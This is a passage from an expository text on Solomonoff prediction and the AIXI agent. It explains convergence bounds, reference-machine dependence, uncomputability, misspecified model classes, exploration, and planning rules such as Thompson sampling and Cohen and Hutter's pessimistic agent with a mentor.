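The inequality holds for every history, so it also holds for the average over the histories that the true world might produce. The average version is more useful. On a single step the mixture may by chance lose less than the true model, but no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, so the expected excess loss at each step is zero or more. The sum of these expected losses can stay below 100 bits forever only if they shrink towards zero. The expected number of steps on which the mixture's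 predictions are bad enough to lose at least an extra 0.1 bit on average is at most 1,000.

If the true world is deterministic, the limit also applies to the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the agent always guesses the percept with the highest probability under the mixture. When a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit to the mixture's loss. The true model has zero loss in a deterministic world, so if its prior weight is $2^{-100}$, the mixture's loss never exceeds 100 bits and the agent makes at most 100 wrong guesses in total.

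In a random world, even the true model leads to endless wrong guesses, so what matters is how many more the mixture adds. Leike proves a limit on this number when there are two possible percepts and their true probabilities always stay some distance from 1/2. For example, if the likelier percept always has a probability of at least 0.6 and the true model has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture adds at most 693 wrong guesses on average. If the true probabilities can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, the number of extra wrong guesses can keep growing, but each then matters little because the two percepts were almost equally likely.

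### What follows from the limit

For an agent that acts, the main consequence is that its on-policy predictions converge to the truth. Leike shows that, for any policy the agent follows and any class that contains the true world with positive weight, the mixture's estimate of that policy's future reward approaches the true value with probability 1.

The convergence also extends to statements about the unlimited future. Leike uses the example of an observer in a world where all ravens are black. At any time the observer has seen only finitely many ravens, yet its credence that every raven it will ever see is black approaches 1. The result relies on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires the observer to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true world.

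However, the agent may never find out which model is true. Suppose that in one model, pressing A gives a reward 80 percent of the time from the start. In another, it gives a reward half the time for the first ten presses and 80 percent of the time after that. After the tenth press the two models make identical predictions, so their relative weight never changes again. Both predict the future correctly, though the first ten presses may have left the wrong one with slightly more weight. Models that differ only about actions the agent never takes also keep their relative weights, which can do real damage.

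Leike and Hutter proved that an agent that always picks the most probable model, the one with the smallest sum of description length and loss, may keep switching models forever, even though its predictions converge.

The limit also leaves open when the errors will occur, because it caps only their total. For example, suppose a world produces zeros for a trillion steps and ones from then on. Its description is only slightly longer than that of a world that produces zeros forever, because "a trillion" is a short phrase. Both models predict the first trillion percepts correctly. If the world that changes is the true one, the agent makes a large prediction error at step one trillion and one, which the limit allows.

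With the simplicity prior, this means the agent always has some doubt. Leike points out that even on a completely regular sequence, the mixture's probability for the next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. This is because the pattern might always break at some later step that has a short description. The agent also cannot check how much of its 100 bits of excess loss it has already incurred, because it would need to know the true probabilities.

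### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. The pattern of button A has a short description in a programming language with a built-in command for counting in threes, but may have a long one in another language. Two agents with different reference machines therefore have different priors and make different predictions from the same history.

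The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates the other machine's language into its own. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, the shortest description of anything is at most $c$ bits longer on the first machine than on the second. Switching from the second machine to the first therefore adds at most $c$ bits to the limit on excess loss.

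This helps only if $c$ is small compared with the amount of experience. An interpreter of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, would raise a limit of 100 bits to 10,100. Worse, $c$ can be as large as we like, because someone can design a machine to make any chosen model short. Suppose one such machine needs 1 bit to encode the model in which A pays for the first 1,000 presses and never again, and 20 bits to encode the model in which A always pays. After 1,000 payouts, both models have a likelihood of 1. If they are the only models with much weight, the agent puts the odds against another payout at about 524,000 to 1. When A pays again, the agent loses about 19 bits on that press and then recovers. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the new riddle of induction. Any finite record fits both a natural continuation and a strange one, and we need a further reason to call the natural one simpler.

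Leike accepts that, because of the constant, no finite-time guarantee holds for all machines, but adds that prediction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. Sterkenburg considers the problem more serious. If we fix the sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, the complexities they assign to it can differ by any amount. For any two machines, there are also sequences on which their predictions never come to agree, although such sequences have probability zero in every computable world.

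One remedy is to choose a natural machine, such as one with few rules, which is sensible in practice. But Sterkenburg observes that the convergence theorem applies equally to all universal machines, so preferring a natural one needs some other justification. If the agent also chooses actions, a bad prior can keep it from ever exploring.

### Why no computer can use this prior exactly

To find the shortest description of a model, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs will still be running when we check, and in general we cannot know whether they would eventually produce the right output. The prior is therefore uncomputable, which means no program can calculate it, however long it runs.

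No computable prior can cover all the same worlds, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable method of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a computable sequence on which it fails. At each step, we run the method and make the next symbol the one it gives the lower probability, or either one in a tie. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. It therefore loses at least 1 bit at every step, while a model that generates the sequence loses nothing.

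The class includes machines that get stuck because, with the well-behaved models alone, the mixture would lie outside the class it averages over. Leonid Levin, who put Solomonoff's theory on a rigorous footing around 1970, used the larger class, which contains its own mixture. A program can also approximate this mixture's probability for a whole history from below, by running more and more programs and adding up the weights of those that fit. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate that ratio from below. A program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and nobody can tell when to stop. AIXI's exact actions are even harder to compute. Leike proves that no such series of estimates can find them in general, although one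 can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best.

Solomonoff answered that the theory can serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this advice has much content, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. Putnam's argument also applies to every approximation, so none keeps the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

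This also weakens the earlier reply about reference machines, because the long-run agreement it relies on is not guaranteed for computable approximations. Uncomputable priors based on different machines almost certainly come to agree eventually, since each gives some weight to every world the other does. But their computable approximations may rule out different worlds, and then they can disagree forever.

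There are also computable priors with weaker guarantees. Leike discusses the speed prior, which divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes to produce the history. If a program can compute a deterministic world in time proportional to the square of the history's length, the excess loss has no fixed limit but grows only with the logarithm of that length. After a million percepts, the logarithmic term is about 40 bits. The guarantee covers only worlds that a program can compute reasonably fast, which seems an acceptable restriction for an agent that has to run on real hardware.

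### Whether the theory justifies simplicity

Some advocates present the theory as a foundation for Occam's razor. They argue that an agent that favours short descriptions is certain to predict well in the end, so favouring short descriptions is rational.

The proof of the limit does not support this, because it requires only that the true world have a positive weight, whatever the length of its description. A prior that shuffled the weights at random among the models would also converge. Sterkenburg makes the same objection and strengthens it with a theorem that feeding coin flips to universal machines produces exactly the same set of mixtures as giving every model on the list some positive computable weight. Feeding a universal machine bits from a biased source can also produce the same mixture, and then the link between short descriptions and high probability disappears.

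Simplicity affects how quickly the agent learns. With the simplicity prior, the limit is $K(\mu)$ bits, which is small if the true world has a short description. But this is a reason to use the prior only if we already expect the world to have a short description, which the argument was supposed to establish.

One reply is that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. At most 1,000 models can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and a similar limit holds for any other threshold. Since there are infinitely many models and only finitely many descriptions of any given length, very long descriptions must on the whole get very little weight. This is true, but it constrains the prior only weakly, because a prior could still favour longer descriptions over shorter ones for the first billion models and start to decline only after that.

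A better reply doesn't depend on the world being simple. The limit on excess loss compares the mixture with any model in the class and holds for every history, so the model doesn't have to be true. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which aimed to show only that induction succeeds if any method does. The mixture over all computable models predicts nearly as well as any computable method, after an allowance for the length of that method's description. The difficulty is that the mixture is not itself computable, so if only computable methods count as available, the mixture is not one of them.

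Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can actually use is biased towards some worlds, and that we should ask which worlds those are. He applies this to work by Mingard and colleagues on neural networks that compute simple logical functions. When they set a network's parameters at random, it was much more likely to compute functions that a standard compression program could describe briefly. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees no need to treat that compression program as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The useful question is why real data suit this bias. The simplicity prior is likewise best understood as an assumption that the world has a short description in the chosen language, and the theorem shows how much prediction can suffer if it doesn't.

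### When every model in the class is wrong

Practical agents use small model classes, which usually do not contain the true world. A weaker limit on excess loss still holds. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is now that model's prior weight. If the best model predicts poorly, the mixture may predict equally poorly.

If a single model has the lowest log loss, averaged over everything the agent has experienced, nearly all the weight ends up on it. That model can still be wrong, even confidently wrong, about the rewards that matter for a decision. In the earlier example, Model O beat Model R by predicting observations slightly better, but it left the agent guessing at reward.

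Suppose an alarm sounds on one step in every 1,000, and the agent always presses a button when it sounds and always receives a reward for doing so. Model F gives this reward a probability of 0.01, and Model G gives it 0.99. On all other steps, Model F predicts slightly better, losing 0.01 bit less per step than Model G. Over 1,000 steps, Model F saves about 10 bits on the ordinary steps and loses about 6.6 bits more on the alarm step, for a net gain of about 3.4 bits. If the two models started with equal weight, the odds after 10,000 steps are about ten billion to one in favour of Model F. By then the agent has pressed the button during ten alarms and been rewarded each time, but it is almost certain that it will not be rewarded at the next alarm.

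Updating can even replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. Suppose there are only two models, with equal prior weights. One gives heads a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3 (Leike uses two such coins to illustrate a different point). If the real coin is fair, the mixture starts with the correct probability of heads, 1/2. Each head then doubles the odds in favour of the first model, and each tail halves them. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the logarithm of the odds takes a random walk, moving one step up or down at each toss.

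A random walk tends to wander far from its starting point. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 94 percent chance that the odds favour one of the two models by at least 256 to 1. The agent is then nearly certain that the coin is biased toward one particular side, and it gives that side a probability of about 2/3. The favoured side will keep changing forever, although the waits between changes can be very long. Suppose that before each toss the agent can either take 60 cents or bet on a side and win a dollar if it is right. It will nearly always bet, because it expects to win about 67 cents, but it will win only 50 cents on average. The 10,000 tosses are ample evidence that the coin is fair, but under Bayes' rule the agent can use them only to compare the two biased coins.

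The mixture's excess loss over the better of the two models never exceeds 1 bit, but each model loses about 0.085 bits more per toss than a fair-coin model would. If the designer adds a fair-coin model to the class, even with a prior weight of 1/1,000, it will usually have most of the posterior weight within a few hundred tosses.

A class can also do well without containing the exact truth, if it contains models close enough to it. Leike considers a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can calculate. No computable model gives exactly this probability, but some come as close to it as we like. Solomonoff's mixture shifts its weight to closer and closer models, and the share of tosses on which its predictions are noticeably wrong shrinks toward zero.

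Enlarging the hypothesis class cannot protect an agent from an opponent who runs Putnam's construction against it. The opponent would have to compute something uncomputable to use the construction against AIXI. But against an agent that runs on an ordinary computer, the opponent needs only a copy of the agent's program and enough computing time to run it before each move. Agents that are part of the world they model may well meet such opponents.

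## Choosing actions with the models that remain

After five presses in the button example, Model 1 has a posterior weight of 0.696, Model 2 has 0.304 and Model 3 has 0. The agent must now choose its next press. Under Model 1, the best choice is button C, which gives a reward 95 percent of the time. Under Model 2, C never gives a reward, and A and B each give one half the time. The agent has never pressed C, so its history doesn't show which model is right about C.

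### The value of a policy

The value of a policy in a world-model is the reward that an agent following the policy should expect if the model is true. There are two common versions. Cohen and colleagues divide the agent's life into episodes of fixed length and count only the rewards still to come in the current episode. If $h$ is the history before step $t$ and the episode ends at step $m$, the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$ is

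$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m \mid h\,\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi$ means the expected value when $\pi$ chooses the actions and $\nu$ generates the percepts.

The other version has no last step. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite for good and mediocre policies alike, so the agent gives later rewards less weight. It multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1:

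$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; h\,\right].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ rescales the sum so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. Leike defines the effective horizon as the fewest upcoming steps that hold all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. The next 44 steps hold 99 percent of the weight if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next 459 steps do if $\gamma$ is 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores everything beyond this 99 percent horizon misjudges a policy's value by at most 0.01.

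The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate models, using the posterior weights:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\; V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

Suppose the agent has two presses left and does not discount. The policy "press A twice" is worth 1.6 in Model 1 and 1 in Model 2, so it is worth 1.418 in the mixture. The policy "press C, then press C again if it gave a reward and A if it did not" is worth 1.8925 in Model 1 but only 0.5 in Model 2, so it is worth 1.470 in the mixture.

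### The look-ahead tree

With two presses, the agent has 27 deterministic policies, because it picks one of three buttons at the start and one of three after each possible outcome. With three presses it has 2,187, and with ten it has $3^{1023}$. A look-ahead tree finds the best policy without listing them all.

The tree starts from the present history and branches on every action, then on every percept that could follow it, then on every action after that. The agent works backwards from the ends of the branches. Wherever the next event is a percept, it takes the expected value, because the world determines the percept. Wherever the next event is an action, it takes the maximum, because the agent will choose the action. In symbols,

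$$V_\xi^*(h) = \max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid h a)\,\left[\,r + V_\xi^*(h a e)\,\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward in percept $e$, and $V_\xi^*$ is zero once no steps remain. Replacing $V_\xi^*$ on the right with its own definition, again and again, produces an alternating chain of maxima and sums.

The probabilities further along a branch depend on what happened earlier in it. If the agent imagines pressing C and getting a reward, it also has to work out the posterior weights it would then have. This table shows the tree for two presses, with only the best second press included.

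| First press | Result | Probability | Model 1's weight afterwards | Best second press | Expected reward of second press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays | 0.709 | 0.786 | C | 0.747 |
| A | does not pay | 0.291 | 0.478 | A | 0.644 |
| B | pays | 0.361 | 0.579 | A | 0.674 |
| B | does not pay | 0.639 | 0.763 | A | 0.729 |
| C | pays | 0.662 | 1 | C | 0.950 |
| C | does not pay | 0.338 | 0.103 | A | 0.531 |

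The value of pressing C first is the chance that it pays, plus the average of the two second-press values:

$$0.662 + 0.662 \times 0.950 + 0.338 \times 0.531 = 1.470.$$

The same calculation gives 1.426 for A and 1.070 for B. Under the mixture, C is therefore the best choice with two presses left, even though A is the best choice with only one left, when it pays with probability 0.709 against 0.662 for C.

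The agent has no reason to revise this plan later. If pressing C gives a reward, the agent will have the same weights it used for that branch when planning, so it will still choose to press C again. Leike shows that this holds generally if the agent's discounting is consistent over time.

The tree of possible actions and percepts grows exponentially with the number of steps. Three buttons with two outcomes each give six branches per step, so ten presses give about 60 million paths. An agent with a camera has far more possible percepts, and practical programs explore only a sample of the branches.

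### Why two presses favour C

The mixture agent presses C first, although A is more likely to give a reward, because the result helps it choose its second press. If the agent had to choose its second press in advance, its best choice would be A, worth 0.709. If it presses C first and chooses its second press after seeing the result, that press is worth 0.808 on average. The difference, 0.099, is the value of the information from pressing C.

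Information has value in this calculation only if it could change what the agent does. The information from pressing A is worth only 0.008. Pressing B changes the weights, but the information is worth nothing because A is the best second press whether or not B gives a reward.

Choosing C over A therefore lowers the expected reward from the first press by 0.047 and raises that from the second by 0.092, a net gain of about 0.04. If the agent knew which model was true, its expected reward from the second press would be 0.813, so full knowledge is worth 0.104. One press of C provides about 95 percent of that value because it separates the two models almost completely.

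The agent explores whenever it calculates that exploring is the better choice, without any special instruction to do so. Leike notes that the best policy for the mixture is not pure exploitation, or collecting only the rewards the agent already knows about.

Whether C is worth trying depends on the weights and on how many presses remain. If Model 1's weight were below about 0.63, an agent with two presses left would choose A first. With ten presses left, trying C once beats never trying it as long as Model 1's weight is above about 0.26, because the agent has more presses in which to benefit from a discovery. But an agent that starts with too little weight on the right model can calculate, correctly given its weights, that a test is not worth making, and then it may never learn that the model is right.

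### Four ways to use the weights

Planning in the whole mixture is AIXI's rule. There are at least three others.

An agent can plan using only the most probable model. It can also use Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between two treatments. The agent draws one model at random, with the posterior weights as probabilities, and follows the best policy for that model for a while before drawing again. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects the most probable models until together they hold more than a set share of the posterior weight, then picks the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

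For a single press, the rules give these answers.

| Rule | Choice | Reward the rule counts on |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mixture | A | 0.709 |
| Most probable model | C | 0.95 |
| Thompson sampling | C about 70 percent of the time, otherwise A or B | 0.95 or 0.5 |
| Worst case among models holding 90 percent of the weight | A | 0.5 |

The whole mixture and the worst-case rule both pick A. In the mixture, A has the highest average expected reward. The worst-case rule has to include both models to cover 90 percent of the weight, and A's lowest expected reward in those models is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for B and 0 for C. If the rule had to cover only 60 percent of the weight, it would include only Model 1 and pick C.

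### AIXI is optimal on average under its own prior

The precise sense in which AIXI is optimal uses a single score for each policy, its value before any percept arrives, averaged over the models by their prior weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

Legg and Hutter proposed this score as a formal measure of intelligence. It equals the policy's value in the mixture at the start, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that value. It follows almost directly that no policy has a higher average score than AIXI over all computable worlds when those worlds are weighted by AIXI's own prior.

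A guarantee for each world separately would be more useful, but traps make strong guarantees of this kind impossible. Leike gives an example, taken from Hutter, with two possible worlds. In one, taking action $\alpha$ first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and taking action $\beta$ first leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it receives a reward of 0 forever in one of the two worlds.

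Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike shows that every policy has this property if the class contains all computable worlds. If a rival seems to beat a policy, there must be a first point at which the two choose differently. Some computable world leads up to that point, then gives reward 1 forever after the original policy's choice and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse in that world. Even a policy that always repeats one useless action is therefore Pareto optimal, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

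The average score does distinguish AIXI from other agents, but only for a given prior. Leike proves that, whichever prior we use to score agents, there is another prior whose AIXI agent scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible if we score it with the right prior. Genewein and colleagues describe this kind of ideal agent as a theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. That is fair to the mathematics, but the best agent is different for each prior, and the theory does not determine which prior to use.

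The average score also doesn't ensure that AIXI eventually acts well in the world it is in. Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable worlds, AIXI stops exploring too soon and stays well below the best achievable value.

### Following one model at a time

Planning in the most probable model takes much less computation, because the tree needs the predictions of only one model. Its predictions for the policy the agent follows still converge to the truth, but they can be badly wrong before then. With two presses left, the agent expects a total reward of 1.9 from pressing C twice, although even the best policy has an expected total of only 1.470 under the mixture. The agent also ignores how much reward it could lose if another model is true, so it would press C even if Model 2 predicted that doing so would end all rewards forever.

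An agent that plans this way also gives no value to finding out which model is true, because it plans as if it already knew. Here it tests C only because C looks best in Model 1. The agent needs some other reason to explore when the action that looks best would teach it nothing.

The agent designed by Cohen and colleagues picks the most probable model at the start of each episode and plans with it until the episode ends. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1. The expected information gain is how far the agent expects the mentor's episode to shift its weights on world-models and on hypotheses about the mentor.

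The expected sum of the squares of these chances, over all episodes, is provably finite. If the chance of an exploratory episode is $p$, the information expected from such an episode is proportional to $p$, so the expected gain is proportional to $p^2$. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the total information it can gain is finite. The chance that the mentor intervenes therefore tends to zero. In the long run the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that its classes contain the true world and the mentor's true policy.

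A simple model can also be a good guide to where to search. In the maze where the dispenser never failed, the simplest-model agent that Aslanides tested checked the tiles in order. A mixture planner with equal prior weights, which looked only a limited number of steps ahead, moved deeper into the maze before it had finished searching the beginning.

Thompson sampling has a stronger long-run guarantee than AIXI. In Leike's version, the agent follows each sampled model for one effective horizon. He proves that in every world in the class, the expected gap between the value of what the agent does and the best value still available shrinks to zero.

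One way to see why this might work is to divide the models into three groups. In the first group, a model's best policy is also nearly the best in the true world, so drawing one of these models does no harm. Models in the second group predict more reward than the agent can get in the true world. An agent that follows one gets less than predicted, and the model loses weight. Models in the third group predict too little reward, and an agent that follows one may learn nothing, because the world may behave just as the model predicted. But the agent sometimes draws a model from the first group and gets more reward than the third group predicted, which lowers the third group's weights. Leike offers this argument as intuition and proves the theorem another way, because in a random world a lower reward than predicted can be bad luck.

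The guarantee is compatible with traps because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent in a trap where every reward is 0 can do no better, so its gap is zero. The guarantee also allows mistakes to go on forever, as long as they become rare. Leike describes a class of worlds in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a better path may open at some unknown step. In the world where the path never opens, a Thompson sampler keeps checking it. Each time, it continues along the path after turning back would have been better, because it has committed to the model it drew.

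This commitment can lose a lot of reward early on. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted models of a slot machine with 1,001 arms. In every model, arm 1 pays 0.999. A different one of the other arms pays 1 in each model, and the rest pay 0. The best policy for the mixture pulls arm 1, which earns 0.001 less per pull than the arm that pays 1, or 1 less in total over 1,000 pulls. A Thompson sampler instead pulls the arm that pays 1 in the model it has sampled. If it tries a new model at every pull, it needs about 500 attempts on average to find the right arm and earns nothing from nearly all of them. Leike uses an example of this form to show how much worse a Thompson sampler can do than the mixture planner.

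Aslanides found a similar effect in the maze with the unreliable dispenser. In 50 runs, the Thompson sampler never found the dispenser before step 50, and it took much longer to get started than the mixture planner. It still did better than a standard model-free method that explores by occasionally acting at random.

### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter call their agent pessimistic. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the posterior weight its models must cover. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the smallest set of top-ranked models whose weights sum to more than $\beta$, the agent chooses the policy

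$$\arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h),$$

takes that policy's next action, and then repeats the calculation with the updated weights.

In the button example with $\beta = 0.9$, the agent picks A even with two presses left. Model 2 is the worst case for any policy that tries C, so the chance to learn about C doesn't affect the agent's choice. But if A gives a reward three more times in a row, Model 1's weight reaches 0.904, Model 2 drops out of the set and the agent switches to C. With $\beta = 0.95$, this would take five rewards in a row.

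Cohen and Hutter's definition uses the same worst-case model for the whole policy. The algorithm in their appendix is more pessimistic because it takes the minimum over the models again at each step. For "press A, then B", the definition gives 1, which is the total under Model 2. The algorithm would add Model 2's estimate for A to Model 1's estimate for B and get 0.8, which is lower than the total either model predicts.

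Since pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws a world-model and a hypothesis about the mentor according to their posterior weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

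For a single press, the pessimist's worst-case value is 0.5. Suppose it is sure that the mentor would press C. With probability 0.696 it draws Model 1, in which the mentor's press is worth 0.95, or 0.45 more than the worst-case value. If the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, it falls below 0.45 with probability 0.225, so the agent hands control to the mentor about 16 percent of the time. If the mentor then presses C and it gives a reward, Model 2 is ruled out, and the agent can press C on its own.

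Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent gives positive prior weight to the true world and the mentor's true policy, the value of its policy is, in the long run, at least as high as that of the mentor's. Under the same assumption, the probability that the agent consults the mentor falls to zero. Both results require the real rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The agent must be able to imagine a reward of zero, but it must never receive one, so a button that gives no reward would have to give a small one instead.

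Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event $E$ that a program of limited complexity could recognise from the history and the latest action, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. The proof relies on a copy of the true world-model, altered to predict low reward once $E$ happens.

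1. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model, and let $\mu_E$ make the same predictions until $E$ happens and predict a reward of zero forever afterwards. The class contains $\mu_E$ because it contains every model up to a certain level of complexity, and checking for $E$ does not exceed that level.
2. Until $E$ happens, both models give the same probability to every percept, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The weight of $\mu$ is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the weight of $\mu_E$ is unlikely to either.
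3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent's set of models therefore always includes $\mu_E$. Any policy that causes $E$ immediately then has a worst-case value of zero.
4. The agent either prefers a policy with a higher worst-case value or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, hands the choice to the mentor.

The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

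$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of the gloomy copy. (Cohen and Hutter write this weight as $w(\mu)$ multiplied by a constant that depends on $E$.)

The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing $E$, and once $E$ has happened, the agent may cause it again. We can therefore conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen only if we trust the mentor not to cause one.

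The bound also requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-100}$, a 99 percent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be no more than about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a long initial period, which would give the true model a much larger weight. This helps only in part, because that period cannot change the ratio of $\mu_E$'s weight to $\mu$'s. If $\mu_E$ takes 50 more bits to describe than $\mu$ and the prior halves the weight for each bit, then even with nearly all the weight on $\mu$, $1-\beta$ could be no more than about $9 \times 10^{-18}$. An agent that cautious has to take seriously a vast number of improbable models in which something new ends in disaster. It may need its mentor for a very long time, and the theorems put no limit on how long.

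The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the same caution keeps the agent from causing unprecedented benefits. As a corollary, Cohen and Hutter show that as $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided that a program of limited complexity can recognise such actions.

However, the agent still behaves differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. They prove that, at any level of pessimism below 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. The agent has learned from the mentor that both actions are safe, and it uses that experience to choose the better one more often.

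## Predictions the agent's own actions never test

The pessimistic agent learned that heads and tails were both safe because it saw its mentor choose them. An agent without a mentor can learn only from its own actions, because a world-model's likelihood covers only the percepts that followed the actions taken. If two models assign the same probabilities to those percepts but disagree about everything else, each new percept multiplies both likelihoods by the same number. The ratio of the models' weights therefore stays the same as in the prior, however long the agent runs.

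The convergence results cover only on-policy predictions, which are about what follows the actions the agent takes. They don't cover off-policy predictions, which are about what would follow other actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not the value of those it doesn't try. This is a problem for a planner, which has to compare the values of both.

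### The dogmatic prior

Suppose button A always gives a reward of 0.4, and the agent considers two models of button C. In the open model, C always gives a reward of 1, while in the punishing model, a single press of C permanently ends all reward. The open model is true, but the agent starts with a prior of 0.3 on it and 0.7 on the punishing model.

On the scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, pressing A forever is worth 0.4 under both models. Switching to C is worth 1 under the open model and 0 under the punishing one, for a weighted average of 0.3. So the agent presses A and receives 0.4, as both models predicted. The weights don't change, so the agent keeps pressing A forever and gives up 0.6 per step. If the punishing model's weight had been below 0.6, the agent would have pressed C at once and learned which model was right.

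Leike and Hutter prove that a prior they call dogmatic can lock AIXI into almost any behaviour in this way. To construct one, they start with an ordinary mixture $\xi$ over all computable worlds, any computable policy $\pi$, and any small positive number $\varepsilon$.

1. Define a world-model $\nu$ that gives the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as every action matches $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it predicts a reward of 0 forever.
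2. Form a new mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It still gives every computable world a positive weight.
3. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts give every percept the same probability. Their rescaled weights therefore stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.
4. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ overall, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
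5. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ under both parts. If this exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ recommends is the only optimal one.

The theorem therefore requires $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$, so the policy's expected future reward under the original mixture must stay above the threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the punishing part has a weight of about 0.91, and departing from the policy has a value of at most 0.091. A policy that yields 0.11 per step is enough to keep the agent following it, even if an untried button would give a reward of 1 every time. If the policy's expected future reward falls below the threshold, the agent risks little by departing and may do so.

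In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, Leike and Hutter's agent can get stuck on a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids getting stuck in this task, because it ignores the threat of later punishment. A Bayesian agent also avoids it in Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, provided its effective horizon keeps growing. Leike notes that if the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent stuck even there.

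### Why the convergence bound still holds

The bound on excess loss limits how badly the mixture predicts the percepts the agent receives. In the example with buttons A and C, the true model has a prior weight of 0.3, so the bound is 1.74 bits. If the agent pressed C once, it would incur exactly that loss and learn which model is true. Because it never presses C, its error about C persists without worsening its predictions of the percepts it does receive.

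In Leike and Hutter's construction, the rescaled mixture also makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary one on histories that follow $\pi$. Both mixtures therefore get the same score on the percepts in those histories, so the agent could not have detected the problem by scoring past predictions.

The long-run agreement between priors based on different universal machines, which *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also discusses, covers only predictions. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no corresponding guarantee for its actions, since changing the machine can permanently change how it behaves and how much reward it earns.

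A similar limit appears when several Bayesian agents learn about one another. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. If their hypotheses include the truth, the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. The policy may still not be the best response to the facts, because beliefs about actions that nobody takes can remain wrong.

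### Exploring more than the weights recommend

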